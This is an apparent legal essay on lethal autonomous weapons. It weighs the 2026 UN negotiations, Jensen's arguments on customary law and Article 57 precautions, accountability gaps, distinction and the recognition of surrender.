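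The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the group agreed on elements of a possible instrument. The report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Sari considers this description only a mixed success because it leaves key questions open. It might cover a sensor that is merely capable of feeding data to such a weapon. It also leaves unclear whether a commander who set the weapon's limits hours earlier has intervened.

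The United States and Russia forced negotiators to remove several safeguards in exchange for agreement, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by artificial intelligence, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which cited an investigation by *The Washington Post*. Citing the same investigation, the Xinhua correspondent Tan (2026) wrote in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* that on the last day the two delegations each brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting and made changes faster than smaller delegations could follow. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the group's report understated its progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

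The decision whether to negotiate belonged to the Convention's Review Conference in November. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* announced the campaign's count of supporting States. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen States wanted one within a year.

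Because the conference works by consensus, the majority kept making concessions. Løvold describes how a proposed protocol became an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and then an instrument of unspecified type. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The talks ended just before five in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays a report in *The Guardian*. States agreed only "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be binding. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that they had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

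Jensen's premise that States have no consensus therefore still holds. The best evidence is that in September States deleted from the draft a clause on human review of targets, which was close to the rule whose existence he denies. The size of the majority makes little difference. A customary rule does not need unanimity, but the International Court of Justice has looked for support from the States that a rule especially affects, and here these include the United States and Russia, both major military powers.

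The deletion is limited evidence of how governments view existing law, because they often accept a weak text to keep talks going without changing that view. They were also unsure what a new treaty would do. Løvold reports that one draft in November would mainly have clarified or codified existing law, with new rules only where necessary. A State that wants a treaty may think the law has a gap, which would support Jensen's position, or it may want to write down a duty that it thinks everyone already has.

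The American position also gives Jensen less support than it seems to. The Lieber Institute describes the United States as arguing that existing law demands human judgment in distinction, proportionality and precautions. Under the expert group's 2019 guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft, humans remain responsible for complying with the law and cannot delegate that responsibility to machines. Ney's successors thus reject a fixed standard of control but accept the need for human judgment. Jensen goes further, writing in his article on precautions that the rules do not require human judgment in targeting decisions.

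So the lack of consensus supports Jensen's narrower claim, that no customary rule requires a person to select and engage each target, but not the broader claim that it makes no legal difference whether any human exercises judgment. American policy may yet move closer to the broader claim. Tan reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, and that the government had not published the new version by late September.

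### Whether States should build them

The absence of a prohibition does not by itself support Jensen's conclusion that States should keep developing these weapons. His argument also depends on the claim that the weapons would protect people better, and the international lawyer Yuval Shany raised a problem with this claim in 2025. The law of armed conflict permits soldiers to kill enemy fighters but does not oblige them to. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy conscript washing in a river, but may also decide to spare him. A machine built to fire whenever the law allows would never spare him, so it could kill more people than a soldier would while following every rule.

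This is a problem for Jensen's own argument, because he promises greater protection for those who fight as well as for civilians. Suppose the soldiers in the hypothetical case, out of mercy, did not shoot 40 fighters whom they could lawfully have targeted. Replacing the soldiers with the machine would avoid ten misidentifications but might kill those 40 fighters, and a count of legal errors would not include their deaths.

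An army could program some restraint, such as forbidding the machine to fire at anyone running away. A machine can also risk waiting, since it has no life of its own to protect. But programmers would have to specify the cases in advance, and mercy often depends on circumstances they didn't foresee.

Kevin Jon Heller, another international lawyer, doubts that the merciful sniper is typical. In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that critics compare machines with an idealised person who sees accurately, reasons calmly and controls their anger. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such person exists, least of all in combat. Soldiers can use the same freedom to spare a conscript or to avenge a dead friend. Heller's argument is a good answer to the assumption that human judgment protects civilians, but it does not show that machines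 would protect them better.

The record in Afghanistan supports his point about human error. Reviews of US operations there found that mistaking civilians for fighters was a leading cause of civilian deaths. In February 2010 a drone crew watched a three-vehicle convoy in Uruzgan province for hours and reported it as hostile. Helicopters then attacked it, killing as many as 23 civilians. In August 2021 US forces followed an aid worker's car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

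It is less clear that a machine would have avoided these mistakes. In Kabul, intelligence reports had warned that Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla in its next attack, and the aid worker was driving one. The Americans had plenty of video and time. They erred by trusting a description that fitted an innocent man, and an autonomous weapon with that description as its target profile could have done the same.

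## Precautions in attack and who answers for a machine's errors

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take precautions against mistakes like the one in Kabul. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, Jensen goes through the article clause by clause and finds no insurmountable legal obstacle to autonomous weapons. He argues that each clause prescribes an analysis that a machine may one day carry out as well as a person, or better.

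Suppose that at six in the morning an officer launches a loitering munition to search a coastal district for enemy air-defence radars. The munition can fly for nine hours and finds radars by detecting their signals. The district contains one military radar on a bare hilltop, another beside a village school, and a civilian radar at a small airport. Friendly bombers will cross the district at eight.

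### Six duties and one munition

Article 57 opens with a duty to take constant care to spare civilians in all military operations, which covers the munition's flight as well as its strike. Jensen quotes Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, who argue that an autonomous aircraft should be able to avoid civilian air traffic and should not crash into civilian objects when it loses its link to an operator. He treats this as something engineers can design for. The munition must therefore keep clear of airliners and, if its engine fails, come down somewhere harmless. The second Tallinn Manual, to which Jensen contributed as an expert, interprets "constant" care in cyber operations as requiring awareness of the situation throughout, not only during preparation. By that standard, the officer could stop paying attention after launch only if the munition could monitor the district itself.

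Before an attack, the planners must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Jensen sees only one legal argument against leaving this to a machine, which is that a human must take part in selecting targets, and States have not agreed on that. The remaining question is whether the munition can distinguish the two military radars from the airport's, which is among the easier tasks of this kind. As the ICRC points out, a military radar is military by nature, so its status is unlikely to change between launch and strike.

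But "everything feasible" may require more than Jensen acknowledges. If the munition has a working video link and an operator could check the picture before it dives, the rule seems to require that check wherever it would reduce the risk of a mistake. If the enemy is jamming the link, the check is no longer feasible. Article 57 could thus require a human to verify the target in one attack and not in the next, without any general rule about human judgment.

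The planners must also choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm or at least minimise it. Jensen argues that most of the law of war applies regardless of the technology used. He quotes Marco Longobardo, who writes that the rules protecting civilians are the same for swords, drones and robots. Here the officer would have to compare the munition with the alternatives. If jamming the radars for an hour would protect the bombers just as well, the officer should not launch the munition. A person makes nearly all of this choice before launch, though the munition might still pick a dive angle that throws fragments away from the school.

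On proportionality, Jensen relies on Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the rule need not always depend on what a reasonable military commander would have decided, the test lawyers usually apply. Critics of autonomous weapons invoke the Martens Clause, but Kurosaki argues that a clause meant to protect people should favour a weapon that harms fewer of them.

To apply the rule, the munition would have to estimate how many civilians are near a radar and weigh the danger to them against the value of destroying it. That value depends on events elsewhere. The ICRC accepts that an army using loitering weapons against radars, as part of a larger attack on air defences, may weigh each strike in light of the whole attack. At half past seven, with the bombers on their way, the radar beside the school matters a great deal. By noon the bombers have gone home and destroying the radar may gain much less,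 but its signal is the same. The officer could set the munition to shut down at nine, but then the officer would be making the judgment about proportionality, not the machine.

Attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful. Jensen notes that some weapons have never allowed this after launch, and quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first rock thrown in anger. He still writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, using information from outside or evidence they gather themselves. This standard is demanding, because a munition that detects only radio signals cannot tell that children have just come out of a nearby school, and would fail it without a camera or a link to someone who can see them.

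Finally, when several targets offer a similar military advantage, attackers must choose the one that endangers civilians least. If destroying either military radar would open the bombers' route, the munition must attack the one on the hilltop. Diving at the first signal it detected would break the rule if that signal came from the radar beside the school.

Jensen concedes that this choice "inherently requires judgment" and says a weapons review would probably have to test whether the machine can make it correctly. He also thinks the clause favours autonomous systems, because they can loiter and gather more information. He quotes Ashley Deeks on how artificial intelligence could help soldiers decide whether someone is holding a video camera or a rocket launcher. But Deeks is describing software that makes recommendations to people, so the example supports giving commanders better advice much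 more strongly than it supports letting the weapon decide.

Article 57 also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Jensen does not discuss this duty. The officer could probably omit a warning here, since it would prompt the radar crews to switch off. Before an attack on a fixed target such as a bridge, someone would have to give the warning, which would be harder if the weapon itself determined the time of attack.

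### Those who plan or decide

Article 57 assigns several of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Critics argue that an autonomous weapon leaves nobody in that position to hold responsible. Jensen answers that the phrase has always covered many more people than the one who pulls the trigger.

He finds support in the records of the conference that drafted the Protocol. The Swiss delegation complained that the wording was unclear and might burden junior soldiers with a responsibility that belonged to higher ranks. Switzerland said it would interpret the duties as applying only to the high command, and Jensen cites similar statements from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. The official 1987 commentary acknowledges this concern but reports that a very large majority wanted one provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may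 have to make grave decisions about civilians. Jensen infers that the phrase covers all levels of command, including whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle. He then extends responsibility to the people who research, produce, review and approve the weapon.

The history supports Jensen on commanders but not on engineers. The delegates argued about how far down the ranks the duties should apply, and the passages he quotes do not mention designers. An engineer who tuned the munition's receiver five years before the war did not plan or decide upon an attack in any ordinary sense.

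Jensen's best illustration comes from Merel Ekelhof's post for the ICRC's blog, *Autonomous weapons* (2018). An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a night of thick cloud and heavy rain. The briefing includes the coordinates, aim points and an estimate of civilian harm. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates by satellite. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or carries out a legal analysis. Ekelhof, whose research drew on conversations with more than fifty practitioners, concludes that militaries distribute control among many people, so it is a mistake to look for control only in the person operating the weapon.

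Jensen is right that if this attack is lawful, the law cannot require the person who releases a weapon to assess the target personally. But intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander had examined this particular compound and approved it before take-off. With the loitering munition, the officer approved a district, a period and a type of signal, but nobody approved an attack on the radar beside the school. Ekelhof's example shows that people can exercise judgment earlier and higher in the chain of command, but not that an attack can go ahead without it.

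### Duties without culprits

Jensen concludes that a broad reading of the phrase "leaves no accountability gap". His conclusion is plausible if accountability means that somebody had a duty, but much less plausible if it means that somebody will answer for the result.

Suppose the munition hits the airport's radar and kills four technicians. The engineers had tested the receiver against every radar they knew of, but the airport had recently installed a new model. The reviewer relied on the tests, and the officer relied on a map that did not show the new radar. They all had duties, and they may all have fulfilled them. Even if someone was careless, most war crimes require intent, so a prosecution would probably fail.

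Laura Dickinson offers a partial remedy in her chapter of *The Impact of Emerging Technologies on the Law of Armed Conflict*, a 2019 volume that Jensen edited with Ronald Alcala. The remedy is administrative accountability, meaning the inquiries, sanctions and reforms that a military or another part of government can order without a criminal trial. After the airport strike, the military could hold an inquiry into whether the engineers' library of radar signals was out of date. If it was, the military could discipline whoever had neglected it and ground the munition until the problem was fixed. Jensen and Alan Hickey also contributed a chapter to the volume, on using new technology to improve compliance with the law.

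Jensen cites Dickinson to support his broad view of accountability. But she recommends administrative measures partly because the intent requirement limits the reach of criminal law, and that limit is much of what critics mean by an accountability gap.

In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) study Israel's use of Lavender and a second system, Gospel, in Gaza, and find a "dangerous accountability chasm" even when software only advises people. Some lawyers favour strict liability, which does not require proof of fault. Scharf and Bazzy would rather have judges adapt the existing rules on commanders' responsibility for their subordinates and on assisting a crime. If judges still have to adapt those rules, Jensen was too quick to say that there is no gap. But their study also shows that putting a person between the software and the strike does not close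 the gap.

Kevin Jon Heller argues that such gaps matter only if they are larger than those that already exist with human soldiers. The existing gaps are large, and the Pentagon disciplined nobody for the Kabul strike. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to Heller, accepts that human warfare has an accountability gap but denies that it is inevitable. It also doubts that anyone can cleanly compare human and autonomous warfare, since soldiers increasingly rely on software to help them make decisions. The reply is fair, because failing to punish human mistakes is a poor reason to tolerate mistakes by machines.

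### Whether human judgment comes back

Jensen's answer on accountability is hard to reconcile with his claim that Article 57 does not require human judgment in targeting decisions. If commanders plan and decide on attacks, the duties to verify and weigh belong to them, and they cannot perform those duties without exercising judgment. Jensen writes in the article's abstract that those who plan or decide upon an attack must complete the analysis, but he includes decisions that autonomous systems make "without meaningful human control", so the abstract does not settle the matter. If the machine takes over the commander's duty, Jensen needs to explain why the commander should answer for how it performs.

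The best solution is to separate two decisions. A person judges whether to send this munition over this district for these hours, and the machine then selects a particular radar. This preserves Jensen's claim that a human need not choose each target, but it abandons the idea that the law requires no human judgment.

It also brings him closer to the ICRC, which treats the same phrase as evidence that people must make the legal assessments. The ICRC holds that they must do so before activation and ensure that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The officer would therefore have to shorten the flight and keep the munition away from the village. Jensen would allow a sufficiently capable machine to deal with the village on its own. They still disagree, then, over how far a machine's abilities can justify looser limits.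 This disagreement has practical consequences. The ICRC (2026) warned in March that constraints were loosening on where militaries may use such weapons and against what.

Nathan Wood, who researches the ethics and laws of war at Hamburg University of Technology, defends autonomous weapons with a different argument. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood argues that the duty of distinction falls on the people who use weapons. Critics therefore misread the rule when they ask whether a weapon can tell soldiers from civilians, since a bomb cannot do that either. Wood concludes that an army breaks the rule by using a weapon in the wrong place, and that a weapon's limitations do not make it unlawful everywhere.

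Wood imagines an enemy headquarters in a city, with five to ten civilians among the soldiers inside. Its military value would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. An armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons would kill the soldiers and three to five of the civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood argues that either weapon would be directed at the headquarters, and that the duty to minimise harm would oblige the attackers to use the drone.

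The comparison is a strong argument against banning the drone if the alternative is the bomb, but it is less convincing as an account of distinction. The bomb's civilian victims die because they are near the target, whereas the drone aims at each of its victims individually. Infantry clearing the same building could not shoot a secretary holding a telephone and call it incidental harm from an attack on the headquarters. They would first have to do what was feasible to identify each person. The ICRC takes a similar view of machines and treats each selection of a person or object as a separate attack.

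Wood's argument also gives Jensen only partial support. Both conclude that autonomous weapons can be lawful, but Jensen keeps asking whether the machine can apply the law, while Wood thinks only people can comply with it. If Wood is right, lawful use depends on the judgment of the person who deploys the weapon.

### Vague rules and machines that learn

Jensen quotes a difficult objection from the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who suggests that the law's key terms may be vague on purpose. Vagueness leaves room for context and expert judgment, and lets commanders defend a decision later by explaining how they understood the situation. But a system that learns from labelled examples needs precise labels, which can hardly exist for a deliberately vague rule.

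Jensen responds by showing that no clause of Article 57 excludes machines, which does not really answer the objection. The objection has weakened somewhat since 2019, because language models now work with vague terms without needing each one defined. The lack of agreed answers about proportionality is a more lasting problem, because it makes the rule hard to teach and to test. A commander could set a limit on civilian deaths for the mission, and the machine could apply it, but the commander would then have made the judgment.

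Jensen's exclusion of "cognitive" weapons also weakens his conclusion. He accepts for the sake of argument that technology is not yet capable of human-like judgment, but he also says that choosing among targets requires judgment. The weapons he covers may be unable to comply fully, and he may have excluded the ones that could. He mentions research on computers that incorporate biologically realistic neural networks and thinks it might change the discussion, but he does not pursue it.

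Much therefore depends on the weapons review. Jensen says weapons that change or "learn" on the battlefield need follow-up reviews. He admits in passing that States do not always strictly observe the duty to review. Even a State that does would struggle with a munition that changed its criteria for identifying a military radar five hours into the flight, since no reviewer could examine the change before the munition struck. The ICRC considers a weapon that changes in unforeseen ways after an attack begins likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it unlawful everywhere. An army could avoid the problem by letting the software learn only between missions and reviewing each update before the next flight.

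Buchan (2026) argues that a legal review should also inform commanders about how they can use complex technologies lawfully. This would improve Jensen's safeguard considerably. If the review warned that the munition cannot detect people near a radar, the officer might keep it away from the school. A certificate that the munition is lawful in general would not help the officer much.

### Later work

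In *Technology, Humanity, and the End of War* (2021), a post for Articles of War, Jensen, Laurie Blank, Daphné Richemond-Barak and Larry Lewis criticize governments for neglecting technology that could help to end wars. They suggest using drones to monitor ceasefire lines and biometrics to reunite families. They describe machine-learning tools as better suited to informing human decisions than to making them. That is more cautious than Jensen's articles on weapons, but it is weak evidence that he has changed his mind, because the post has four authors and a different subject.

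Jensen also writes about evidence. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead*, a post from January 2023, Chris Jenks and Jensen imagine a drone that films a possible war crime while a second system directs its flight, enhances the pictures and adds facial recognition. A prosecutor who wanted to use the film would need witnesses to explain how each system worked, even if parts were classified or commercially secret, and the defendant might have a right to confront an accuser that is partly software. Jenks and Jensen think courts may eventually overcome these difficulties but expect inconsistent rulings at first. An inquiry into the airport strike would face the same difficulties, since the munition's records might be the best evidence of what went wrong. Jensen returned to the subject in "Battlefield Artificial Intelligence and War Crimes Prosecutions", a 2024 article with Makayla Beitler.

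In *Emerging Technologies and Targeting During Armed Conflict*, Hofstetter and Jensen (2026) take up the places, actors and means of war that Jensen discussed in his 2013 speech. They argue that the core principles remain robust but will come under increasing pressure, and that States should recalibrate the rules rather than reform them wholesale. They single out precautions and the definition of an attack, among other areas. Their position is more qualified than the 2020 article's, and the loitering munition shows why it needs to be, because it matters a great deal whether an attack begins when the officer launches the munition or when it dives.

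In September 2025 Jensen gave a talk on artificial intelligence and the recognition of surrender and of people who are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight through wounds, sickness or capture. Nobody may attack such people, but they are harder for a machine to recognize than a radar is. The ICRC notes that there is no single agreed way to surrender. Belgium and France regard a white flag as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States regard it as a request to negotiate. A sensor may also have trouble distinguishing a soldier laying down a rifle from one about to raise it. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

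Wood replies that the law protects only those who clearly express an intention to surrender, and that machines can already recognise raised hands and discarded weapons. A pilot strafing a trench cannot reliably identify the wounded either, and the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. This is a good defence of the pilot, who cannot help flying fast and high, but a weaker one of an army that buys a drone with a poor camera, because the army chose that limitation.
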